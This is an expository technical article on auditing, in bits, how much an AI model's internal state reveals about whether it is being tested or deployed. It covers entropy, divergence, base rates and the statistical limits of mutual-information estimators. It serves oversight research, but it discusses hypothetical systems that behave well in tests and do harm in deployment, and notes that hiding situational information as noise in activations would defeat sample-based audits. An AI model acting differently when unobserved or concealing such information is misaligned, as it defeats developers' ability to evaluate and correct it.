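# Measuring in bits how much an AI system knows about its situation

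## The question and the quantities it needs

An AI system can have information about its situation, such as whether someone is testing it, which stage of development it has reached, and what state its surroundings are in. How much it has matters to developers because they use safety tests before release to predict how a system will behave afterwards, and those predictions are less reliable if the system can tell the two settings apart and behave differently in each. Information theory, which Shannon founded in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), measures such information in bits. Mutual information is the number of bits one variable carries about another.

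In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six language models a set of prompts, half from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, and half from MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty. As each model read a prompt, the researchers recorded its activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally) at the last position of the text. They reduced these to a single score that measures how far the activations lie along one direction. They had worked out this direction beforehand from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator.

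The situation variable *S* represents the fact of interest, whether the system is being tested or serving a real user, and we treat it as random. The system's internal state *R* is its activations, or whatever memory it has. An audit is a measurement meant to support a claim about how much information *R* contains about *S*.

### Awareness of what?

The literature has several definitions of situational awareness, which differ somewhat in scope. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives the most exact one. A model is situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how people train, test and deploy models like it, if it can recognise which of those stages it is in, and if all this knowledge is self-locating, meaning that the model connects it to itself. The paper illustrates self-locating knowledge with Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia. He reads in a newspaper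 that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication, but he will not look for the pills until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same distinction. Language models already had plenty of factual knowledge by then, and the paper defines situational awareness as the further skill of identifying which of that knowledge applies to the model and its current context, and using it to choose actions. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs*, define it more briefly as self-knowledge, inference about one's situation, and action on both. But Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, start from cognitive science and define it as awareness of the environment, so causal inference and planning count towards their score, and recognising the current stage is only one of four components.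 Two papers that report "situational awareness" may therefore have measured rather different things. The narrower sense is more useful for audits, and covers a system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its ability to act on that knowledge.

Evaluation awareness is the part of this knowledge that concerns whether the present interaction is a test or real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, define it as the capability to distinguish the two, and set aside a model's propensity to consider the question unprompted and act on its conclusion. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) doubts that evaluation awareness is a single property and proposes a collection of partly related internal and behavioural phenomena instead. That seems right, and it is a good reason to fix *S* and *R* before measuring anything, because the amount of information in a model's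 activations can be very different from the amount in its written answers.

In the talk *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra expects models to gain more and more of the relevant skills, with no sharp line between those that lack situational awareness and those that have it. In this respect, a graded quantity such as bits suits the concept better than a yes or no.

Mutual information also separates knowledge of present circumstances from general knowledge of the world more strictly than the verbal definitions do. A fact that stays the same in every interaction has no uncertainty to remove. A model may know a great deal about how developers build evaluations, but that knowledge is in its parameters during both tests and real use, so by itself it contributes zero bits about *S*. It matters indirectly, because it helps the model interpret the cues in a prompt. Mutual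 information doesn't solve the Brad Pitt problem, because *R* can carry a full bit about *S* in a model that never concludes "this is happening to me".

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks. For a variable with probabilities $p(s)$ it is

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose a model's interactions fall into four stages (deployment, evaluation, fine-tuning, pretraining) with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1.75 bits, which is also the smallest average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the stage. If the four stages were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits. Using natural logarithms instead of base 2 gives the entropy in nats. Papers use both units, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

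Conditional entropy, $H(S|R)$, is the uncertainty about *S* that remains on average once *R* is known. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I(S;R) = H(S) - H(S|R).$$

Shannon showed that knowing one variable never increases the average uncertainty about another, so mutual information cannot be negative. It also cannot exceed $H(S)$, because $H(S)$ is all the uncertainty about $S$ there is to remove.

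Suppose an auditor reads a single flag off the system's internal state. The flag is up in 90% of tests and 10% of real interactions, and half of all interactions are tests. Before looking at the flag, the auditor has 1 bit of uncertainty about *S*. Afterward, whether the flag is up or down, the probabilities are split 90/10, which has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The flag therefore carries 0.531 bits (0.368 nats) of information about *S*.

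The same number turns up by another route. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution *P* lies from another, *Q*:

$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are identical, and it is not symmetric. The divergence of a 90/10 split from a 50/50 split is 0.531 bits, while the divergence of 50/50 from 90/10 is 0.737 bits. Mutual information is the average divergence of the probabilities after looking from the probabilities before, so a look that always moves 50/50 to either 90/10 or 10/90 provides 0.531 bits. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give an equivalent form, the divergence between the joint distribution of the two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. This form is useful because an auditor can imitate independence by shuffling the data so that each internal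 state is paired with the label of some other interaction.

Audits rely heavily on the data processing inequality: if *T* depends on *S* only through *R*, then $I(S;T) \le I(S;R)$. Processing can lose information about *S* but cannot create it. For example, if the flag above passes through a faulty wire that reverses it one time in ten, the output agrees with *S* in 82% of cases, and the information drops from 0.53 bits to 0.32.

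The inequality gives a lower bound on how much the internal state *R* holds about *S*. A model or an auditor computes scores, written answers and actions from *R*, so *R* must hold at least as much information about *S* as any of them reveals. The inequality also gives an upper bound. If *R* depends on *S* only through the input, it can hold no more information about *S* than the input does, so no model, however capable, could tell test inputs from real ones if the two had exactly the same distribution.

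The inequality also implies that a reversible transformation leaves mutual information unchanged, so an encrypted prompt carries exactly as many bits about *S* as the plain text. Mutual information does not measure how much of that information a given reader could use.

### The auditor chooses the distribution

All of these quantities depend on both the system and how often *S* takes each value, which somebody chooses in an audit. If tests make up half of all interactions, *S* has an entropy of 1 bit. If they make up 1%, its entropy is about 0.08 bits, and that is all the information a model with perfect knowledge of its situation can have about *S*. The table shows the flag from the worked example at four base rates, with its error rates unchanged.

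| Share of tests | Entropy of *S* (bits) | Information in the flag (bits) | Share of raised flags that are tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.531 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.211 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.025 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.0025 | 0.9% |

The flag has the same AUROC, 0.90, in every row. (AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random test above a random real interaction, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance.) In *EvalDetectBench*, Li and colleagues use AUROC as their main measure and note that it does not depend on the balance of the classes. Information in bits does depend on it, so converting a published AUROC into bits requires a base rate and, in general, the full distribution of scores. People who build fraud detectors know the effect in the last column well. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a defence that stops 90% of attacks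 and lets 99% of harmless interactions pass. Its precision, the share of its interventions that hit a real attack, is 47.6% when attacks are 1% of traffic and 0.9% when they are 0.01%.

In the 1% row, a raised flag increases the chance of a test from 1% to 8.3% and the uncertainty about *S* from 0.08 to 0.41 bits. Shannon's result still holds because it concerns average uncertainty, and the flag stays down most of the time.

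The right base rate depends on the question. Equal shares of tests and real use suit comparisons between models, and test sets tend to be close to that split; the 413 evaluation and 333 deployment transcripts in *EvalDetectBench* give *S* an entropy of 0.99 bits. The true share suits questions about a model's actual traffic. It is probably best to publish separate distributions of *R*, or of a score derived from it, for tests and for real use, because anyone can then calculate how many bits the score carries at any base rate.

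Besides the base rate, the auditor must choose which tests and which real interactions to compare. This choice is harder and can matter more. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of evaluation awareness two to three orders of magnitude more often in traditional alignment evaluations than in production traffic, while the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of production. A model that has most of a bit of information about *S* on the traditional evaluations might have very little on the simulated ones.

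The measured information also depends on which prompts are compared. MASK questions differ from WildChat conversations in subject and style, so an internal state that encodes only the subject will carry plenty of information about *S* for those two sets of prompts, but this may not generalise to others. Li and colleagues found a subtler version of this problem. The identity of the model that wrote a deployment transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in how test-like other models judged it, when it should have explained none. An audit that takes its tests from one model and its real conversations from another can therefore measure knowledge of authorship instead. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute summarised tasks from their own everyday use of a coding agent and reran them in an evaluation environment, which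 separates cues in the task from cues in the surroundings.

### Three claims of unequal difficulty

An audit might conclude that the system holds some information about *S*, that it holds at least *k* bits, or that it holds at most *k* bits, and each of these conclusions is useful in safety work.

A warning requires showing only that $I(S;R)$, the information a model's internal state *R* carries about its situation *S*, is above zero or at least *k* bits. If *R* separates tests from real use at all, a clean test record is weaker evidence about deployment than it looks, and a developer deciding whether to throw out an evaluation will want to know whether the amount is nearer 0.5 bits or 0.005. By the data processing inequality, any function of *R* that predicts *S* on fresh interactions gives a lower bound on $I(S;R)$, though the number of samples limits how high a bound anyone can certify.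 The model's written output can also provide a lower bound. If it remarks "this is a test" more often in tests than in real use, its internal state holds at least as much information about *S* as the remark does.

To show that a model knows little about its situation, we need to establish that it has at most *k* bits of information about it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new language model, compares how often the model says it is in a test when given evaluation prompts and when given deployment prompts, and notes that a lack of such statements is not evidence that the model is unaware. A failed predictor doesn't establish the bound either, because another might succeed. The bound must hold for every possible function of *R*, including those nobody has tried.

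Yet this claim would be useful for much of safety testing. Cotra points out that most simple safety tests give the same result for a safe model and for one that recognises its situation and behaves well while people are in control. Showing that a model cannot recognise its situation would rule out the second explanation.

To rule out a system that does harm only outside tests, *k* would have to be far smaller than 0.1 bits. Suppose half of all interactions are tests, and a system does something harmful in 1% of its real interactions and never in a test. Its actions then carry about 0.005 bits about *S*, and its internal state needs to hold no more than that. If it does harm in one real interaction out of a thousand, the figure is 0.0005 bits. If only 1% of interactions are tests, *S* has just 0.08 bits of entropy, so even a system that always knew whether it was being tested would satisfy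 a ceiling of 0.1 bits.

The alternative is to make the inputs themselves uninformative, which is the aim of simulated deployment. Cotra doubts how far this can go, because convincing a widely deployed system that it is still in training two years earlier would require removing every trace of how its deployment had changed the world. Developers also have a reason to tell their systems more about what is going on, since better-informed systems are usually more useful.

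## Mathematical limits on any estimate from samples

An auditor has only *N* samples from the distribution that links *S* and *R*, each consisting of one interaction's value of *S* and the internal state that went with it. A bound computed from such samples is distribution-free if it holds with the stated confidence whatever distribution produced them. Auditors have good reason to want such bounds, since nobody knows in advance what distribution a neural network's activations follow. But distribution-free lower bounds on mutual information can only be modest, and if *R* is continuous, there are no useful distribution-free upper bounds.

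### How high a lower bound can go

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved the limit on lower bounds. Let *B* be any procedure that turns *N* independent samples of two variables into a number. Suppose that for every possible distribution, this number is no greater than the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for every distribution and every *N* of at least 50, with probability at least 0.96,

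$$B \le 2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the true mutual information, so the most that anyone can certify is the same whether the true value is a thousand bits or a million. Earlier results of this kind applied to particular methods, such as nearest-neighbour estimators, but this one applies to every possible method.

For a million samples, the ceiling is 32.6 nats, or about 47 bits. Doubling the number of samples raises it by only 2 bits. Certifying 100 bits therefore takes at least 9 × 10¹³ samples, which an auditor recording a million interactions a day would need about 250,000 years to collect.

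The proof uses the same calculation as the birthday problem. If someone draws *N* times from *M* equally likely outcomes, the chance that any outcome comes up twice is at most $N^2/2M$, so repeats are rare when *M* is much larger than $N^2$. Suppose a million samples of some variable are all different. They might come from a uniform distribution over $2^{1000}$ outcomes, which has an entropy of 1,000 bits. But a uniform distribution over $10^{14}$ outcomes would also give a million different samples 99.5% of the time, and its entropy is only 46.5 bits. A procedure that reported 1,000 bits in the first case would also report 1,000 bits in the second, which would be wrong.

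McAllester and Stratos extend this to any distribution. For discrete variables, mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a valid lower bound on the information is also a valid lower bound on the entropy. It is therefore enough to show that a lower bound on entropy cannot be large. They sort the outcomes from most to least likely, leave the first $kN^2$ unchanged, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the next $kN^2$. The new distribution has at most $2kN^2$ outcomes, so its entropy is at most $\ln(2kN^2)$. Under either distribution, each outcome beyond the first $kN^2$ is so unlikely that the probability of any of them appearing twice in *N* samples is only about $0.5/k$. If there is no such repeat, the number of outcomes that appear once, twice and so on follows the same distribution in both cases, and the samples contain no other information about entropy.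 The procedure's guarantee keeps its lower bound below $\ln(2kN^2)$ on the new distribution, so the bound must nearly always stay below that on the original as well. Setting *k* to 34 gives the probability of 0.96 and a ceiling of $2\ln N + 4.2$, which the theorem rounds up. The proof also covers continuous variables, because their mutual information is the largest value that any division into discrete bins can reach.

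A companion theorem concerns the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D(P\|Q)$. Even an auditor who knows *P* completely, and has *N* samples from *Q*, cannot certify a divergence of more than $\ln N$ nats. More exactly, if a lower bound is valid with probability $1-\delta$ for all distributions, it stays below $\ln N$ with probability at least $1-4\delta$. The proof mixes a little of *P* into *Q*:

$$\tilde{Q} = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)Q + \tfrac{1}{N}P.$$

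Every outcome is at least $1/N$ times as likely under $\tilde{Q}$ as under *P*, so $D(P\|\tilde{Q})$ is at most $\ln N$. With probability at least 1/4, none of the *N* samples from $\tilde{Q}$ comes from the admixture, so all of them are samples from *Q*. The divergence between *P* and *Q* may be very large because *Q* almost never produces what *P* produces, but *N* samples are too few to establish that something happens less than about once in *N* times.

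*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) considers the case where both distributions are known only from samples, and concludes that the sample size must grow exponentially with the mutual information. An auditor faces this case when they shuffle data to imitate independence and then compare matched with shuffled pairs. If the method treats the two sets only as samples from two unknown distributions, the auditor can certify at most 19.9 bits with a million samples from each, and would need about 10³⁰ from each to certify 100 bits.

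### What the ceiling leaves open

These theorems don't restrict an audit of whether the system can tell tests from real use. *S* has at most 1 bit of entropy there, and the ceiling of McAllester and Stratos is already 18.5 bits at *N* = 50. The ceiling starts to matter when *S* is detailed, such as the full state of an agent's environment or the text of a long conversation.

For a one-bit *S*, a useful certificate is cheap. Suppose an auditor uses the 90/10 flag from the previous section to assign each new interaction a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 of being a test. The average logarithmic loss of these predictions (the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability given to the truth) cannot be less than $H(S|R)$, apart from sampling error. McAllester and Stratos give the standard interval for that error: if the loss never exceeds $F$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the measured average is within

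$$F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the true one. Here *F* is 3.32 bits, so with 10,000 interactions and 95% confidence the error is at most 0.045 bits. The expected loss is 0.469 bits, and the auditor chose equal shares of tests and real use, so $H(S)$ is known to be 1 bit. The audit can therefore typically certify that the system's internal state holds at least 0.49 bits about *S*, with no assumption about its activations except that the samples are independent.

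The theorems rule out a guarantee, but an estimate can still be right without one. McAllester and Stratos themselves propose estimating large amounts of information without a guarantee, by taking the difference of two estimated entropies.

Assumptions about the distribution can also remove the ceiling. For example, if two vectors each contain 128 standard normal variables, and each variable is correlated only with its counterpart in the other vector, with correlation $\rho$, their mutual information is $-64\ln(1-\rho^2)$ nats. This is 153 bits when $\rho$ is 0.9. A few thousand samples determine $\rho$ quite accurately, so they can certify well over 100 bits if this form can be assumed. Without the assumption, the same samples certify at most about 30 bits. The assumption would be hard to defend for a neural network's activations.

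### Why samples cannot certify ignorance

Guaranteeing that a system is ignorant of its situation requires an upper bound on $I(S;R)$, and therefore a lower bound on $H(S|R)$. McAllester and Stratos say that a lower bound on entropy amounts to a proof that no model, however intelligent, could predict the data better than the bound allows, and they are not surprised that samples cannot provide such a bound.

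For a continuous *R*, a birthday argument makes this precise. Suppose half of all interactions are tests, and a system's internal state has the same distribution in tests and in real use, so the system is ignorant of its situation. To build a second system, draw a list of *M* internal states from that distribution and randomly label half of them "test" and half "real". During a test, the second system is in one of the listed test states, chosen uniformly, and during real use it is in one of the listed real states, chosen the same way. Since *R* is continuous, no state is on the list twice, so anyone who had the list could read *S* off *R* without error, which means the second system holds a full bit about its situation.

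The auditor doesn't have the list, so unless an entry repeats, *N* samples from the second system look like *N* independent draws from the first system's distribution, with unrelated labels. With a million samples and a list of 10¹⁴ states, the chance of a repeat is at most 0.5%. A 99% upper bound must be at least 1 bit in at least 99% of audits of the second system. This holds for every list, so it also holds on average over lists. The same procedure must therefore give a bound of at least 1 bit in at least 98.5% of audits of the first system, which knows nothing. Longer lists bring this figure arbitrarily close to 99%. The argument works for any *S* with finitely many values and any true amount of information, so no distribution-free upper bound can reliably fall below $H(S)$, the bound available without any samples.

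*On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander, 2020) proves a closely related result about any consistent estimator, meaning one that converges to the truth for every distribution as samples accumulate. The proof takes *R* to be uniform between 0 and 1, cuts the interval into a very large number of bins and gives each bin a fixed value of *S*. For every sufficiently large number of samples, some assignment of values to bins makes the estimator almost certainly return an estimate near zero, even though *R* determines *S* completely. Consistency therefore gives an auditor little assurance, because the auditor cannot know whether the sample is large enough for the distribution at hand. If *S* is also continuous, like the position of an object, the error can be arbitrarily large. For example, a system that records *S* with extreme precision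 in one interaction out of a billion may hold a great deal of information on average, but a million samples will probably miss every such interaction.

A real system would resemble the one with the list only if it encoded *S* in a way that looks like noise, for instance by encrypting it in the last digits of its activations. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce this by accident, but an audit that relies on this judgement about neural networks is no longer distribution-free.

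Work on regression reaches the same conclusion. A system is ignorant if the probability of a test, given almost any internal state, is just the base rate. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies confidence intervals for this kind of probability, that of a yes-or-no label given continuous features. The intervals only have to be right on average over new cases, which is a weak requirement. Even so, any distribution-free interval for the probability must also contain the label itself, 0 or 1, with the stated confidence. As a result, however many samples there are, a 95% interval has an average length of at least 0.95 if the true probability is 0.5 everywhere, and at least 0.75 if it is always either 0.1 or 0.9.

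*One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) showed that for many properties of an unknown distribution, samples can support only one-sided statements. For example, one can say with 95% confidence that a density has at least three peaks, but never that it has at most three, because a fourth could always be too small for the sample to reveal. Donoho's method considers all the distributions plausibly close to the data and reports the smallest value of the property among them. For mutual information with a continuous *R*, this smallest value is an informative lower bound, but the largest value is always $H(S)$, however many samples are collected. A valid lower bound can rise towards the true value as samples accumulate, though perhaps slowly.

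A computer's activations are not strictly continuous, since it stores each number in finitely many digits. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, analyzed the cases between the two extremes. Their result depends on the effective support size, the number of distinct states needed to account for most of the probability. Intervals for the label probability can shrink only if this number is smaller than the square of the sample size, which is 10¹² for a million samples. The reason is again the birthday problem. A million draws from 10¹⁰ equally likely states include about 50 coinciding pairs. In an ignorant system, about half of those pairs would consist of one test and one real interaction, and in the system with the list none would. Coincidences can therefore reveal ignorance even when the samples miss most of the possible states, but with 10¹⁴ states there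 would usually be no coincidences. Lee and Barber also found that their lower limit on the length of the intervals stays the same when the distribution of the features is known exactly, so recording more activations without labels would not lower it. Long prompts rarely repeat, and different prompts nearly always produce different activations, so the effective support size of a language model's full internal state is probably larger than the square of the sample size.

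Upper bounds become possible if the density is assumed to be smooth. Pichler and colleagues assume that the density lies within a known bounded region and that its slope never exceeds a known limit *L*. They divide the region into cells, compute the entropy from the share of samples in each cell, and bound the error. For a single score between 0 and 1, with *L* = 10, a million samples and 5,000 cells, their formula limits the error in the entropy to 0.07 bits with 95% confidence. Mutual information combines several such entropies, so its error would be larger. A system needs only 0.005 bits to do harm in 1% of its real interactions and never in tests, and even an error of 0.07 bits is too large to rule that out. In ten dimensions, dividing each dimension into only ten steps gives ten billion cells, far more than a million samples can fill, and a language model's activations have thousands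 of dimensions.

Both assumptions are necessary, and no data can confirm them, since a density with one very narrow spike looks the same in a sample as a smooth one. But an engineer can make the smoothness assumption true by adding Gaussian noise of known strength to the variable. Pichler and colleagues note that this gives the variable a density with a known limit on its slope. For an audit, the noise would have to be part of the system, so that everything downstream receives only the noisy version, because a bound on a noisy copy made for the auditor would not apply to the original state.

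### Variables with few values

When both variables have a small, known number of possible values, two-sided bounds on their mutual information exist and need no further assumptions. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) derives them in two steps. A known inequality limits how far the observed frequencies are likely to be from the true probabilities, and a second limits how much the mutual information can change over that distance.

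One of the paper's examples happens to have the same probabilities as the flag, with a true value of 0.531 bits. From 100,000 simulated samples, the simplest version of the method gives a 95% interval from 0.38 to 0.69 bits. A refined version, which uses the observed frequencies instead of assuming the worst case, narrows this to between 0.516 and 0.551. Repeated simulation suggests that the best possible interval would run from about 0.525 to 0.537. In a second example, the true value is 0.105 bits. The simple interval starts below zero, so it does not rule out zero information, while the refined interval runs from 0.05 to 0.16.

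Their formula also gives a number of samples that is always enough. The table shows this number for 95% confidence and a margin of ±0.1 bits, when *S* is one bit and the summary of the internal state has a given number of possible values.

| Possible values of the summary | Samples that suffice |
|---|---|
| 2 | 270,000 |
| 10 | 1.2 million |
| 100 | 14 million |
| 1,000 | 190 million |

For the two-valued flag, a margin of 0.005 bits would take about 230 million samples.

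These intervals apply only to the summary, not to the state behind it. An auditor can always sort activations into a few bins and compute an interval for the bins. The lower end of that interval is also valid for *R*, by the data processing inequality, but the upper end is not, because binning may discard information. Stefani and colleagues therefore claim only the lower bound for variables with infinitely many values. The upper end is useful when only the summary matters, for example when it is the only signal that one part of a system passes to another.

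The sample sizes in the table are probably far larger than necessary. Research on estimating entropy from counts suggests how much smaller they could be, and it applies to mutual information because $I(S;R) = H(S) + H(R) - H(S,R)$. The plug-in estimator treats the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. It works well when the number of samples is much larger than *k*, the number of possible outcomes, and badly otherwise, because it misses outcomes that haven't appeared yet. In 1958 the mathematician Dobrushin suspected that a better method existed, since estimating entropy, a single number, should be easier than estimating all *k* probabilities. Valiant and Valiant's *Estimating the Unseen* confirmed this with an estimator that needs only on the order of $k/\log k$ samples, and proved that no estimator can use fewer, up to a constant factor.

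Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, completed the picture by including the desired accuracy. To estimate entropy to within $\epsilon$ with probability 0.9, whatever the distribution over *k* outcomes, the best method needs a number of samples of the order of

$$\max\left(\frac{\log^2 k}{\epsilon^2},\ \frac{k}{\epsilon\log k}\right).$$

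The first term comes from random variation and the second from bias. With a million possible outcomes, the best estimator starts to work at around 70,000 samples and the plug-in estimator at around a million, both up to a constant that the theory doesn't specify. For the last row of the table, where *S* and the summary together have 2,000 possible outcomes, the formula gives about 12,000 samples for a margin of 0.1 bits. The unknown constant could raise this considerably, and the errors in the three entropies add up, but a gap of four orders of magnitude leaves plenty of room for better intervals than those of Stefani and colleagues. An auditor would still need explicit constants to turn the rate into a certificate.

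Paninski's *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (2003) shows that the most common estimators, if misapplied, can give arbitrarily poor results even with unlimited data, and that the usual confidence intervals drastically understate their errors, so error bars from standard software are not a reliable guide. Bias corrections do not reliably help when there are few samples relative to the number of bins. Paninski also reports a theorem by Antos and Kontoyiannis for variables with infinitely many discrete values. For any estimator of entropy or mutual information, and any rate of convergence, there is a distribution for which the estimator's error shrinks more slowly than that rate. The guarantees in this part of the theory therefore require a finite, known set of possible values.

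### Limiting what reaches the system

The other way to support a claim of ignorance is to control the input. Suppose a developer takes prompts from real traffic and, after the model has computed each answer, tosses a coin to decide whether to send it to the user or keep it as a test result. The coin does not affect anything the model receives, so $I(S;R)$ is zero by construction, however complex the activations are, and the developer needs no samples to show it.

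This works for single answers, but longer tasks are harder. An agent's actions bring back responses from files, websites and people, and in a test some of these are simulated. Engineers would have to find every way the simulated responses differ from real ones and limit how much each difference could reveal. Suppose one interaction in a thousand contains a detail that reveals whether it is a test, equally often in tests and in real use, and the inputs are otherwise identically distributed. The input then carries at most 0.001 bits about *S*. That is far below any bound the sampling methods above could certify for a full set of activations, but it is twice the 0.0005 bits needed for harm in one real interaction out of a thousand.

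## Nonparametric estimators and their biases

An auditor who cannot control the input has to estimate $I(S;R)$ from samples, without a guarantee that the answer is accurate. The oldest methods are nonparametric, meaning they work from counts or distances between samples and fit no model. They take little compute and need no training, but each can be badly wrong, sometimes with so little scatter in its estimates that the auditor may not notice the error.

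### Counting in bins

The simplest method divides the range of each variable into bins and applies the plug-in estimator to the counts in every combination of bins. One error arises because bins merge different states, which loses information, and another because the frequencies in a finite sample differ from the true probabilities. Narrower bins reduce the first error and increase the second.

The second error can produce a positive estimate when there is no information. Suppose a score computed from the internal state *R* is unrelated to *S*, and an auditor has 50 tests and 50 real interactions, whose scores fall into 50 bins with two samples in each. In about half of the bins, the two labels agree by chance, so the bin seems to predict *S* perfectly. Each of the other bins contains one test and one real interaction, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The estimated conditional entropy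 is therefore about 0.5 bits, and the auditor concludes that *R* carries 0.5 bits about *S* when it carries none. With 100 bins and one sample in each, the estimated information would be 1 bit.

In general, chance makes a sample look more uneven than the distribution it came from, so the plug-in estimate of entropy is too low on average. For *m* possible outcomes and many samples, the shortfall is about $(m-1)/2N$ nats. In the sum $H(S)+H(R)-H(S,R)$, the joint entropy usually has by far the most outcomes and the largest shortfall. Since it enters with a minus sign, the information comes out too high. If all combinations of the $m_S$ values of *S* and the $m_R$ bins can occur, the excess is about

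$$\frac{(m_S-1)(m_R-1)}{2N}\ \text{nats}.$$

The Miller-Madow correction, from 1955, adds the missing $(m-1)/2N$ to each entropy. It works well when samples are plentiful. With 1,000 samples in the same 50 bins, the plug-in estimate averages 0.036 bits and the correction removes 0.035 of them. With 100 samples it removes only 0.35 of the 0.5 bits, and that assumes the auditor knows that all 100 combinations are possible. The usual version counts only the outcomes that have occurred, and removes about 0.17 bits. Paninski showed that in the extremely undersampled case the correction recovers only half a nat of an entropy's bias, however large the bias is, because *N* samples cannot occupy more than *N* bins and $(m-1)/2N$ therefore stays below one half.

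Paninski also points out that the bias of the information can be downward, contrary to the common belief that it is always upward. If *R* determines *S*, the errors in $H(R)$ and $H(S,R)$ are identical and cancel, leaving only the downward error in $H(S)$.

Binning whole layers of a network quickly becomes unreliable as the layers get larger. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, drew 1,000 samples of *D* independent binary variables, whose true entropy grows in proportion to *D*. The plug-in estimate began to fall below the true entropy at around seven or eight variables and levelled off near $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, because by then nearly every sample was unique. By their criterion, 800 samples are enough for about seven binary neurons and 10,000 for about ten.

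### Distances to neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, replaced the bins with distances between samples, which gives finer resolution where there are more data. Their method, KSG, is probably the most widely used estimator for continuous variables. For samples of two variables *X* and *Y*, it works as follows.

1. Define the distance between two samples as the larger of their distance in *X* and their distance in *Y*.
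2. For each sample *i*, find the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. This marks out a square around the sample.
3. Count the other samples that are closer than this distance in *X*, whatever their value of *Y*, and call the number $n_x(i)$. Count $n_y(i)$ in the same way.
4. Average over all samples:

$$\hat{I} = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \langle \psi(n_x+1) + \psi(n_y+1) \rangle.$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If we replaced it with the logarithm, each sample would contribute roughly $\ln\frac{kN}{n_x n_y}$. This is the log of the ratio between the share of samples in the square, $k/N$, and the share we would expect if *X* and *Y* were independent, $(n_x/N)(n_y/N)$. Suppose there are 1,000 samples and *k* = 3. A sample with 50 others close to it in *X* and 50 close to it in *Y* contributes −0.01 nats, because independent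 variables would also put about three samples in the square. If both counts are 10, the sample contributes 3.1 nats, or 4.5 bits.

The digamma function appears because the logarithm of the probability inside a region extending to the *k*-th neighbour averages exactly $\psi(k)-\psi(N)$ for any distribution. To turn this probability into a density, and so into an entropy, the method assumes that the density is constant across the region. This assumption is the main source of error, which grows with the size of the region. Estimating the three entropies separately with the same *k* would use a larger distance in the joint space than in *X* or *Y* alone, so the errors would not cancel. KSG instead uses the joint-space distance for all three entropies, with a different number of neighbours in each. The terms that contain the distance then cancel exactly, and the errors from uneven density partly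 cancel.

The cancellation seems to be complete for independent variables. In all their tests with such variables, Kraskov and colleagues found an average of zero to within about 0.001 nats, though they could not prove that this always holds. They recommend *k* between 2 and 4 in general, and a much larger *k*, up to half the sample size, for testing independence, where only the random scatter matters.

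KSG assumes that no two samples have identical values, which fails for a yes-or-no *S*. Kraskov and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny amount of noise. If the two values of *S* are also placed far apart, a sample's *k* nearest neighbours all share its label, and the formula depends on how many samples with the other label are at least as close in *R* as the *k*th neighbour. If there are no such samples, and half of all samples are tests, the estimate is 1 bit. If the labels are thoroughly mixed, the estimate averages zero.

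### Strong dependence

KSG has a ceiling. The *k* nearest neighbours are close in both variables, so $n_x$ and $n_y$ can never be much smaller than *k*, and this limits the estimate to $\psi(N)-\psi(k+1)$. With 1,000 samples and *k* = 3, it cannot exceed 8.2 bits, even if the truth is 100. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, turned this into a theorem. They used a variant of KSG with rectangles instead of squares. For two scalar variables with any joint density, an estimate within $\epsilon$ nats of the true information *I* requires

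$$N \ge e^{-(k-1)/k}\, e^{\,I-\epsilon} + 1.$$

The number of samples must therefore grow exponentially with the information. For example, let *X* be uniform between 0 and 1, and let *Y* be *X* plus uniform noise of width one millionth. *X* and *Y* share 19.9 bits, and estimating this to within 0.1 nats with *k* = 1 takes at least 900,000 samples. In simulations, the number needed was higher still and grew at the same exponential rate. This limit applies to the KSG estimate itself, while McAllester and Stratos's limit applies to guaranteed lower bounds from any method.

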